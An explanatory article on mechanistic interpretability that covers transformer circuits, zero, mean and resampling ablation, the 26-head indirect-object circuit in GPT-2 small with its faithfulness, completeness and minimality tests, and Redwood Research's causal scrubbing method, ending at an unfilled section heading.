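# Testing circuit explanations of neural networks: faithfulness, completeness, minimality and causal scrubbing

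## Circuits, ablation and the claims being tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training sets the network's weights, often billions of numbers, but nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. Researchers try to recover it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to working back from a compiled program to readable source code. Researchers often propose a circuit, a small subset of the network's parts and connections that they claim produces one behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase or ending a sentence with the right name. Such claims are harder to check than to make, because a network has many parts and more than one explanation may fit what researchers observe. The main tests change values inside the network and measure the effect on the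 output.

### The transformer as a graph

Most of these circuits come from transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in many models also encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network), which processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often studied in this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

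Each part reads the vector at a position and adds its own output to it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier parts. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. Information stays in the stream unless a later part cancels it by writing its negative, so a head in layer 10 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote.

An attention head does two separable jobs. Its output at position i is

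output(i) = W_O · Σⱼ A(i,j) · W_V · x(j)

where x(j) is the residual stream at position j. The weights A(i,j) are the attention pattern. They add up to one over the current and earlier positions, and they fix how much the head draws from each. The matrices W_V and W_O fix what the head reads there and what it writes. The pattern comes from a matching step: the head computes a "query" vector at position i and a "key" vector at every position j, and attention is high where the two align. Where the information comes from and what information it is are thus different questions, with different weights behind them.

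Since every part of the model reads from and adds to a shared stream, one can draw the whole model as a graph. A node is a part, such as a head or an MLP layer. An edge carries the output of one part to another as input. A path is a chain of edges from the model's input to its output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) adopts the definition of a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

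The same model can be drawn as different graphs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that every multiplication could be its own node, but most researchers stop at heads and MLP layers to keep the graph manageable. Wang and colleagues use a slightly finer division, with a separate node for each head at each token position. Edges allow more precise experiments than nodes. Changing a node's output affects every later part that receives it, whereas changing one edge directly affects only the part at the end of that edge. Suppose head A influences the output and head B receives input from A. A researcher can test whether A acts on the output directly, and not only through B, by changing just the edge from A to the output. Changing all of A's output would not distinguish these two cases, because it would alter both paths at once.

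### The induction head

The best-known small circuit continues repeated text. If a passage contains the token A followed by B, and A then comes up again, the circuit makes B a more likely continuation. Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer transformers that they had trained without MLP layers, and worked out the steps from the weights:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at B's position attends one place back and writes onto B a label that amounts to "follows A".
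2. In the second layer, at the later A, the induction head forms a query from the current token, A. Its keys include the labels from the first layer, so the best match is at B.
3. The induction head attends to B, copies it, and raises the model's score for B as the next token.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Its keys describe each position by the token before it. This requires at least two layers, because a head in an earlier layer must write the previous token's identity into the residual stream before the induction head can match on it.

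Elhage and colleagues also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Ordinary facts about which words go together are useless on such a sequence, but the heads still attended where the mechanism requires. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) later defined an induction head as any head that does the copying on repeated random tokens, because reading the mechanism off the weights is much harder in large models with MLP layers. This definition leaves some ambiguity, since a head can meet it without anyone having checked how it finds B.

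### Two ways to score an output

A transformer's last step gives each candidate token a score, called its logit, and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling them to add up to one. The logit difference is the right answer's score minus the score of a chosen wrong answer. Wang and colleagues use it for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56 on such sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. By design, the measure doesn't change when a part of the model raises every name's score by the same amount.

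Loss takes the whole distribution into account. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many examples, so lower is better. Some researchers instead measure how far the altered model's probabilities are from the intact model's. Li and Janson's reason for doing so is that a fragment of a model can beat the whole model on a narrow task if other parts of the model reduce accuracy on that task while improving it elsewhere. A circuit that left out those parts would score very well on the task but misdescribe the model.

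### Three kinds of ablation

Ablating a part of a network means replacing its activation, the value it outputs on a given input, to remove the information it carried. The rest of the network then runs as usual. The replacement can be zero (zero ablation), the part's average activation over a set of reference inputs (mean ablation), or its activation on another, randomly chosen input (resampling ablation).

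An invented example shows how much the choice can affect the results. Suppose a head outputs a single number: 12 when the right answer is "Mary" and 8 when it is "John", with the two equally common. The shared 10 signals that a name comes next, and the 2 above or below it signals which name. Later parts of the network have learned to subtract 10 and use the remainder as Mary's logit minus John's. If no other answer is possible, the results are as follows (losses use natural logarithms).

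| | Value used | Logit difference on a "Mary" prompt | Logit difference on a "John" prompt | Average logit difference | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact head | 12 or 8, to match the prompt | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Mean ablation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Resampling ablation | 12 or 8, at random | 2 or −2 | 2 or −2 | 0 | 1.13 |

Zero ablation removes both the name and the constant 10. The later parts still subtract 10, so the missing constant has the same effect as overwhelming evidence for John. Wang and colleagues object to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, later parts may rely on the average as a fixed offset, and the method gave them noisy results.

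Mean ablation removes the part of a head's output that varies across inputs and keeps the part that is constant. The model then assigns the names equal probability, which seems the right response to missing information. However, this head never produces the mean value of 10 on any actual input.

Resampling ablation also keeps the constant and breaks the link between the head's output and the prompt, and it uses only values that the head produces. But half the time it supplies the wrong name. Li and Janson distinguish deleting information from inserting false information, which they call spoofing. In their two-input example, the intact model gives probability 1 to the right answer. Deletion should leave a fifty-fifty guess and a loss of log 2, about 0.69, while inserting the other input's activation puts all the probability on the wrong answer and makes the loss infinite. A rise in loss under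 resampling can therefore reflect both the missing information and the false information. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* nonetheless uses resampling instead of the standard zero and mean ablations.

The average logit difference falls to 0 under all three methods, and only the loss differs. Real circuits can be just as sensitive to the choice of ablation method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits in larger models that keep some of their accuracy under mean ablation but almost none under zero ablation.

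The reference inputs determine what counts as constant. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but preserves the information that the text is English and concerns a location, while using an Italian sentence about the Colosseum changes the language and keeps the landmark. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names because averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the task depends on.

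### Enough, needed, or correctly described

A researcher who presents a circuit may be making any of three claims about it:

- **Sufficiency:** these parts are enough to produce the behaviour. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives.
- **Necessity:** the model needs these parts. The test ablates them and leaves the rest alone.
- **Mechanism:** these parts compute what the researcher says they compute.

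Even in tiny systems, a part can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a part C that reads from A and B. If C needs both inputs, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one in an otherwise corrupted run doesn't bring it back. If either input is enough for C, restoring A or B alone recovers the behaviour, and ablating A or B alone does no damage. A researcher who ablates parts one at a time will then conclude that the model can do without both.

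GPT-2 small contains something close to the either-or case. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in it that copy the right name to the output only after an experimenter ablates the heads that normally do so. The backups usually compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which they made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablating the original head showed only about 30% of its real effect.

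A sufficiency test can also overstate the role of a single component. In another toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that reads both words raises the score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean activation in a corrupted run brings back the answer, which makes the neuron look sufficient by itself even though that activation depended on the head having copied "Nobel" in the clean run. Ablation in the clean run shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and both words.

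Neither kind of result establishes the mechanism. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that a second algorithm could do the induction head's copying where the residual stream carries position information, as it does in GPT-2 small. An earlier head at the second A could look up the position of the first A, and the induction head could then attend to the position after that. Ablating the induction head breaks the copying under either algorithm. Changing the label on B from "follows A" to "follows C" would distinguish the two. The head should then find B from C instead of from A if it uses the textbook algorithm, and behave as before if it uses the positional one.

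Even a successful intervention must be interpreted carefully, because a claim about mechanism is about the computation the unmodified model uses. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes cases where an inserted activation reproduces the right output through components that are normally dormant. Papers do not always distinguish claims about an intervention's effect from claims about mechanism. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions its causal claims required. The papers often gave scores such as faithfulness, or the size of an ablation effect, instead of a defense of those assumptions.

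### Attention pictures and plausible stories

Attention patterns are easy to draw and look like a record of what the model used, but they show only part of what a head does. In the formula for a head's output, the pattern gives the weights A(i,j) and leaves out what the head reads and writes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers have argued since at least 2019 over whether attention patterns explain a model's output. Elhage and colleagues observe that heads with nothing to match often attend to a default token and move almost nothing from it, so a strong line between two words may have no matching effect on the output. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the right name, just as the heads that output it do, but lower its score.

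An accurate attention pattern can also hide the dependence that matters. An induction head's pattern correctly shows that the head attends to B, but not that it does so because of the label the previous-token head put on B. The previous-token head's own pattern shows only that it attends one token back.

Verbal explanations carry a similar risk. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes work on BERT, an earlier language model, in which people interpreted a direction in the model's internal space by looking at the texts that activated it most strongly. Their interpretations differed dramatically depending on which dataset the texts came from. Other researchers obtained plausible descriptions for directions picked arbitrarily. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a description of what a part does should count as a hypothesis until someone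 has tested it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that observation of this kind supports only claims about association. A claim that one thing affects another requires an intervention. An ablation is an intervention, but it establishes only the effect of a specific replacement on the prompts tested, according to the measure used.

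## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality in the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the IOI task in GPT-2 small and devised three numerical criteria to test it: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The circuit did well on most of the tests but failed the hardest one. Later work on circuits has adopted, changed or criticized all three criteria.

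### The task and the proposed circuit

The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in first names, places and objects that are each a single token. Every template came in two versions, one for each order of the two names. On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues claim that it does so by a three-step algorithm, applied here to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

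1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The 26 heads fall into seven classes. Head 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | Claimed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
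| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | Send the same signal by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The final word | Read the signal at the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The final word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
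| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | The final word | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | The final word | Take over when the name movers are gone |

The circuit includes each head only at the position where it acts, or 1.1% of the model's head-and-position pairs. Which heads belong in the circuit is partly a matter of judgment, and an earlier abstract by Wang and colleagues counted 28.

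### Working back from the output

To find these heads, the researchers started at the output and worked backwards with path patching, a technique they introduced. It measures how one head affects another part of the model while blocking every route that runs through other heads. Suppose the question is whether head 8.6 influences where name mover 9.9 looks, which depends on the query that 9.9 computes. The procedure is:

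1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on a version of it with three unrelated names, saving all activations from both runs.
2. Run the IOI sentence again, with head 8.6's output taken from the three-name sentence and every other head held at its original output. Save the query that 9.9 would now compute.
3. Run the IOI sentence a last time, give 9.9 the saved query, and let everything after it recompute.

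The average fall in logit difference over more than 200 sentence pairs measures how much head 8.6 matters to head 9.9's query. MLPs recompute their outputs in the second step, so the "direct" route from one head to another may still pass through them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later developed path patching into a general formalism for claims about which parts of a model produce a behaviour.

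When the researchers patched each head's direct path to the output, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three heads gave the right name 59% of their attention on average. To test whether these three copy names in general, the researchers fed name tokens through each head's value and output matrices and checked whether the same name was among the top five predictions. The name appeared there more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

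They then repeated the search with the name movers' queries as the target and found the S-inhibition heads. They traced the inputs to those heads back to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the induction heads' keys back to the previous-token heads.

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" wherever it appears, or away from the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentence had random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it kept the repeated name but swapped the positions, the logit difference fell to −0.99, so the wrong name now scored higher. Most of the signal is therefore positional. This positional signal appears to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads, since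 replacing their outputs with ones that indicated the wrong position did at least 88% as much damage, while changing only the name did less than 8%.

This is the study's best evidence about mechanism, because the intervention changes what a signal contains instead of removing it. It also makes step 2 of the algorithm more specific by showing that the heads mainly pass along a pointer to a location in the sentence.

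It is less clear why the model has heads that lower the right name's score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads, the negative name movers, hedge the model's prediction, which would limit the loss when it is wrong. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports similar heads in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, on a task where the model labels a sentence after seeing labelled examples. These heads lower the score of whichever label came last. Removing them nearly triples the average margin in favour of the right label, but also leaves the model biased toward the most recent label.

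### The backup name movers

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads with similar jobs. To see whether they had missed any heads, the researchers knocked out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse.

The researchers ran a second round of path patching with the name movers still knocked out, and found that heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers also opposed the right name less, and one of them, head 10.7, had even begun to support it. The researchers kept the eight heads that had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary, and belonged to no other class. Only four of these behave much like ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to John.

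Wang and colleagues guessed that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors models that still work when any one part is missing. But a commenter on *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* relays an author's remark that GPT-Neo, which was trained without dropout, also seems to have some backup heads.

The later paper *Copy Suppression* (2023) analyzes GPT-2 small's weights and concludes that the name movers' output keeps the backup heads from attending to the right name. Ablating the name movers therefore frees the backup heads to attend to it. The negative heads, by contrast, attend to the right name partly because the name movers have written it, so they attend to it less when the name movers are ablated.

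In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested whether the heads switch on or respond gradually. They moved the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their normal values to their values for a sentence with the two names exchanged. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers responded linearly, and the outputs of all seven favored the correct name more as the name movers' signal weakened. Head 10.7 responded about seven times as strongly as any other. Two of the listed backups, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded, though the experiment did not alter the third name mover, 10.0. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent emergency response is the release of a connection already active in the intact model.

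The compensation is also specific to the name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to recover the documented backups by removing a set of heads and then ranking the others. When the name movers were removed, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head about 94% of the time. When a random set that did similar damage to the task was removed instead, the figure was 43%, slightly worse than chance.

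An ordinary search of the intact model misses parts like these. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect activation patching assigns to a part also includes that part's interactions with other parts. In the IOI circuit, heads whose importance depends on the state of other heads can therefore look irrelevant or more important than they are.

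### Faithfulness

All three criteria measure performance by the logit difference, averaged over IOI sentences. To run a circuit C on its own, Wang and colleagues mean-ablate every head outside it, at every position. They compute the means over the three-name sentences separately for each template, so that the ablation preserves the grammatical role of each position. F(C) is the resulting average logit difference. For the whole model M, F(M) = 3.56.

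**Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit performs like the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56. The circuit alone thus achieves 87% of the model's performance, the figure later papers usually quote.

The paper's values for F(C) are not quite consistent. A gap of 0.46 puts F(C) at 3.10, but the appendix table for the minimality test gives the intact circuit a score of 2.62, which would be only 74% of the model's score. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) later measured 3.12 for the circuit and 3.48 for the model, or about 90%, which supports the higher figure.

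The formula also compares two averages, so a circuit that scored far too high on half the sentences and far too low on the other half could have a gap of zero.

### Completeness

Faithfulness isn't enough, because a circuit could leave out all the backup heads and still match the intact model, in which they do little. Wang and colleagues illustrate this problem using a model that has two identical, separate paths and gives the right answer if either one works (a logical OR). Suppose the logit difference is 4 when one or both paths work and 0 when both are broken. A researcher who finds only path 1 will measure a faithfulness gap of |4 − 4| = 0, even though the explanation omits half of the mechanism.

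**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when the same parts are knocked out of both. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small,

where C∖K means C without the parts in K. This quantity is the incompleteness score. In the example, let K be all of path 1:

| Knocked out | Circuit = path 1 | Circuit = both paths | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
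| All of path 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| All of path 2 | not in this circuit | 4 | 4 |
| All of path 2 and one part of path 1 | not in this circuit | 0 | 0 |

Path 1 alone now has an incompleteness score of |0 − 4| = 4, the worst possible here. The circuit with both paths scores 0 in every row.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, and they removed whole classes of heads, such as all the S-inhibition heads. Both methods gave only small incompleteness scores. The third method was a greedy search that started with an empty set K, then repeatedly drew ten random heads from the circuit and added the one with the largest effect. According to the text, the search maximizes the incompleteness score, but the printed algorithm picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own performance.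 The researchers ran the search ten times and kept the five worst sets.

Those sets had incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Completeness must hold for every subset, so a single such K is enough to show that the circuit is incomplete. The highest score may be above 3.09, since the search tried only a tiny fraction of the subsets. The sets also gave little hint about what was missing, because they mixed heads from several classes. One consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head.

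Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, attribute incompleteness largely to OR structures and to how researchers search for circuits. Most discovery methods start with a normal run and corrupt parts of it. Of these, methods that estimate each connection's effect separately miss both branches of an OR. Methods that prune step by step remove one branch and then have to keep the other, so the resulting circuit contains only one. The opposite procedure, restoring parts of a corrupted run, finds both branches of an OR but fails on AND structures. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two procedures.

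They also describe a change in what "completeness" means. Because a small sample of subsets may be unreliable, later papers often remove the whole circuit and check that performance collapses. This tests only the case K = C in the original formula. It would catch the mistake of the researcher who found only path 1, but it doesn't test mixed subsets like those from the greedy search, on which the IOI circuit failed. A recent paper may therefore call a circuit "complete" without having tested such subsets.

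### Minimality

A researcher could achieve perfect faithfulness and completeness by calling the whole model the circuit. The third criterion rules this out by requiring every part to make a difference. Simply removing each part and looking for a drop won't work, because in the OR example no single part of either path appears to matter. **Minimality** therefore lets the researcher remove other parts first. For every part v of the circuit, there should be some set K of other parts for which

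|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

K ∪ {v} is K with v added. (The formula in the paper's main text is misprinted, so the version here comes from the caption of its results plot.) In the example, if v is in path 1 and K is all of path 2, the circuit still scores 4 without K but scores 0 without both K and v. So v has a minimality score of 4 and belongs in the circuit.

Removing any of the 26 heads changed the score by at least 1% of F(M), the full model's score, but the sizes of the changes varied widely. With the other two duplicate-token heads already removed, removing head 0.1 lowers the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, a drop of more than a third of F(M). Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 are at the low end. After many other heads have been removed, removing either one lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.41.

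This test is lenient. The researcher chooses K separately for each head and needs only one K that works. The paper also doesn't show that a 1% change is more than an arbitrary head would cause, a question later statistical tests address. Because the test uses the absolute value of the change, it also ignores the direction of the effect. In the appendix table, once name movers 9.9 and 10.0 are removed, removing the third, 9.6, raises the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Head 9.6 passes the test even though it lowers the logit difference in this comparison, when a name mover is supposed to raise it.

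### Smaller circuits that score as well

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler 13-head circuit, which they call naive. It leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46.

Someone choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness would pick the naive one, which leaves out both the backup heads and the negative heads. It probably scores well partly because the errors from these omissions cancel. The negative heads lower the logit difference, while the backup heads mostly raise it.

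The evidence that the 26-head circuit is better than the naive 13-head circuit comes from the easier completeness tests, which remove random subsets or whole classes of heads. In these tests, the model performed much better than the naive circuit, as expected, because the model has backup heads and the naive circuit doesn't. Under the greedy search, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.

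A different test can yield far smaller sets of heads. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the fewest heads that can transfer the answer from one sentence to another. They ran GPT-2 small on one IOI sentence, replaced the outputs of a few heads at the final word with those from a sentence with a different answer, and checked whether the model switched to that answer. Three heads were enough to switch the answer more than 90% of the time, but no single head or pair was. In five models with the same architecture, trained alike except for the random seed, two heads were enough. Across ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, the number ranged from one to five, though all ten runs were at least 91% accurate.

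These small sets are consistent with the 26-head circuit. A name mover's output from the second sentence already reflects what earlier heads computed about that sentence, so the swap identifies the heads that deliver the answer but not the ones that compute it. The variation between training runs does limit how far findings about the IOI circuit apply to other models, since models with similar accuracy on the task may have different circuits.

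### Prompts that break the algorithm

If GPT-2 small works by discarding repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. In a control where the inserted sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4%, so extra text alone doesn't explain the errors.

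The prediction was derived from the circuit and proved correct, which supports the circuit explanation. The researchers note, however, that someone could have found these prompts with enough effort, without knowing the circuit. The 23% error rate is also lower than the algorithm as stated implies. If the model discarded every repeated name, it would discard both names in these prompts and should do no better than guessing.

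Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit on prompts of this kind. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so a perfect match is 1. When Mary appeared twice, the model's logit difference fell to 2.12 while the circuit's was 2.72, a ratio of 1.29. When she appeared three times, the model's was 1.23 and the circuit's was 3.17, a ratio of 2.59. The circuit solved these prompts better than the model did, even though the circuit's own algorithm should fail on them.

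They traced this to the way researchers run a circuit in isolation. The circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", and mean ablation removes their signals everywhere else, including at the second "Mary". The S-inhibition heads then receive a repeated-name signal only for John, so the ablation in effect marks John as the wrong name. Head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but attends mainly to "John" in the isolated circuit.

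Ordinary IOI sentences can't reveal this, because John is the only repeated name in them. The 87% faithfulness score on the original sentences is still valid, but it doesn't show that the isolated circuit decides which name to discard the way the model does. The list of heads carried over to the altered prompts better than the faithfulness score did. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on those prompts, they found all the original heads, along with some extra connections from the added words.

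### What the three criteria left untested

When Wang and colleagues ran the circuit "alone", they ablated only attention heads, so all 12 MLP layers were still working. In a separate experiment, they knocked out one MLP layer at a time. Losing the first reversed the sign of the logit difference, while losing any other did little harm. But when they knocked out all 11 later layers at once, the logit difference fell to −1.1. Like the branches of an OR, the later MLPs are needed as a group even though no single one is essential. The circuit's 26 heads can't do the task without them, and Wang and colleagues don't explain what these MLPs contribute.

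The criteria also test a list of heads, each at a given position, but not the connections between them. All routes among these heads stay open, whether or not the proposed diagram includes them, so some arrows in the diagram could be wrong without changing the 87% figure. The evidence for the arrows comes from path patching and the experiments on position signals. Causal scrubbing, which researchers later also ran on this circuit, tests connections more directly.

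The researchers also report that they did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They lacked time for some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads, including a test of whether the duplicate-token heads detect repeats by comparing tokens. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, they again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of these heads attended to the two names.

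They also averaged every result over all templates and both name orders, which could merge several slightly different circuits into one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces GPT-2's circuits for the two orders separately and finds small differences. Both circuits use the information that the right answer is a proper noun. When the right answer is the second name mentioned, that information also feeds a pathway that marks the second item.

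## How causal scrubbing works

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in December 2022, tests together an explanation's claims about a network's parts, their connections and their meanings, and gives one number for the whole explanation.

An explanation of a network implies that some activations are interchangeable, and causal scrubbing tests whether they are. Suppose a researcher claims that an S-inhibition head passes on only the position of the repeated name. Replacing the head's output with its output on another sentence should then not hurt performance, as long as the repeated name is in the same position, even if the names differ. If the researcher claims that a head plays no part in the task, its output on any sentence should work as a replacement. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps permitted by the explanation at once, then measures how much of the model's performance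 remains.

### The three parts of a hypothesis

Causal scrubbing explains the average value of a function f over a dataset D. Usually f is the model's loss on an example. In that case, each example includes its label, and computing f involves running the model and comparing its output with the label.

A hypothesis about f has three parts, written h = (G, I, c):

- G is a graph of the model's computation. Researchers may group or split the model's parts as they like, provided that G gives the same result as f on every example in D.
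- I, the interpretation, is a simpler graph of the steps that the model supposedly carries out. Its nodes compute features that people can understand, such as "the first number is above 3".
- c maps each node of I to the node of G that supposedly does the same job. No two nodes of I may share a node of G, and every edge in I needs a matching edge in G.

Any node or edge of G without a counterpart in I is unimportant under the hypothesis.

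The map c pairs nodes of I with nodes of G, but it does not specify which activation stands for "above 3" and which for "not above 3". The test therefore checks that if two examples give a node of I the same value, the model should perform equally well with either example's activation at the matching node of G. This is weaker than the claim that the activation represents a feature.

Redrawing G lets researchers state quite fine-grained claims. For instance, they can split a head's output into a predicted value and an error, and claim that only the predicted value matters. They can also make claims about connections alone. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, I is a copy of G without the supposedly unimportant edges, and its nodes pass on everything they receive. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* treats path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing that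 takes less compute, involves no claims about meaning and needs only two inputs per run.

### A worked example

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a model that receives three numbers and a label, True or False. In the model's graph, nodes A, B and C process the numbers and D combines their outputs. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is above 3, B computes whether the second is above 3, and D computes whether at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, C is unimportant, as are the second and third numbers as inputs to A and the first and third as inputs to B.

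The examples (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are both labelled True. The first number is above 3 in both, so the hypothesis allows running the model on (5, 6, 7) with A's activation from (8, 0, 4). It also allows swapping D's activation, since at least one of the first two numbers is above 3 in each example. It doesn't allow swapping B's activation directly, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not.

A full run makes many swaps together. The table shows one possible run, with invented examples after the first two.

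| What needs an example | Requirement | Example drawn |
|---|---|---|
| The run as a whole | None | (5, 6, 7), label True |
| D | Same answer as (5, 6, 7) to "is either of the first two above 3?": yes | (8, 0, 4) |
| First number into A | Same answer as (8, 0, 4) to "is the first above 3?": yes | (9, 1, 1), which supplies the 9 |
| Other numbers into A | None | (2, 7, 3), which supplies the 7 and the 3 |
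| Second number into B | Same answer as (8, 0, 4) to "is the second above 3?": no | (6, 2, 8), which supplies the 2 |
| Other numbers into B | None | (1, 5, 5), which supplies the 1 and the last 5 |
| C | None | (3, 3, 9) |

A now runs on (9, 7, 3), B on (1, 2, 5) and C on (3, 3, 9). D combines their outputs, and the loss compares the result with the original label, True. No node receives the original numbers, and B's answer has changed from yes to no. The hypothesis allows this change because D's example was redrawn first, and the new example, (8, 0, 4), meets D's condition through its first number alone.

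If the hypothesis is right, these changes won't affect the average loss. If D actually uses information from C, or A's output depends on the second number, the loss will probably rise.

### The algorithm

The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. In the pseudocode below, `node` is a node of I and `x` is the example that it must match.

```
scrub(node, x):
    if node is an input: return its value in x
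    r = a random example from D
    for each parent p of c(node) in G:
        if p matches a parent q of node in I:
            y = a random example from D with q(y) = q(x)
            value[p] = scrub(q, y)
        else:
            value[p] = activation of p on r
    return the output of c(node), given these values
```

Each run calls `scrub` on the output node with a random example. The average result over many runs is the scrubbed expectation. If the hypothesis is correct, this should equal the ordinary average of f over D.

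Causal scrubbing takes all the unimportant inputs to a node from one random example, r, and samples a new r for each node. Redwood Research discusses alternatives to this convention. If R and S are unimportant inputs to V, and X and Y are unimportant inputs to Z, a researcher could sample one example for all four, one for each pair, or four separate ones. Each choice tests a slightly different hypothesis, and sampling more examples separately makes the hypothesis more specific because it permits more swaps. But sampling every unimportant input separately would make the result depend on how the graph divides up the model, since an attention layer would get one example as a single node but 12 if it were split into 12 heads.

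The researchers also prove that the algorithm makes the permitted swaps as randomly as possible: it has the highest entropy of all ways of assigning examples to paths that preserve the joint distribution of inputs to each node of I. In the worked example, if the first two numbers in D are usually both above 3 or both 3 or below, A's and B's answers will agree as often in the scrubbed runs as in D. But if the two numbers also tend to end in the same digit, the scrubbed runs won't preserve that pattern beyond what the two answers imply.

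In a comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, one of the method's developers describes scrubbing as a way to compute an especially aggressive prediction from a hypothesis, and regrets having presented it as a test of hypotheses. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a successful one doesn't rule out that some other permitted set of swaps would have failed.

### One copy of the input for each path

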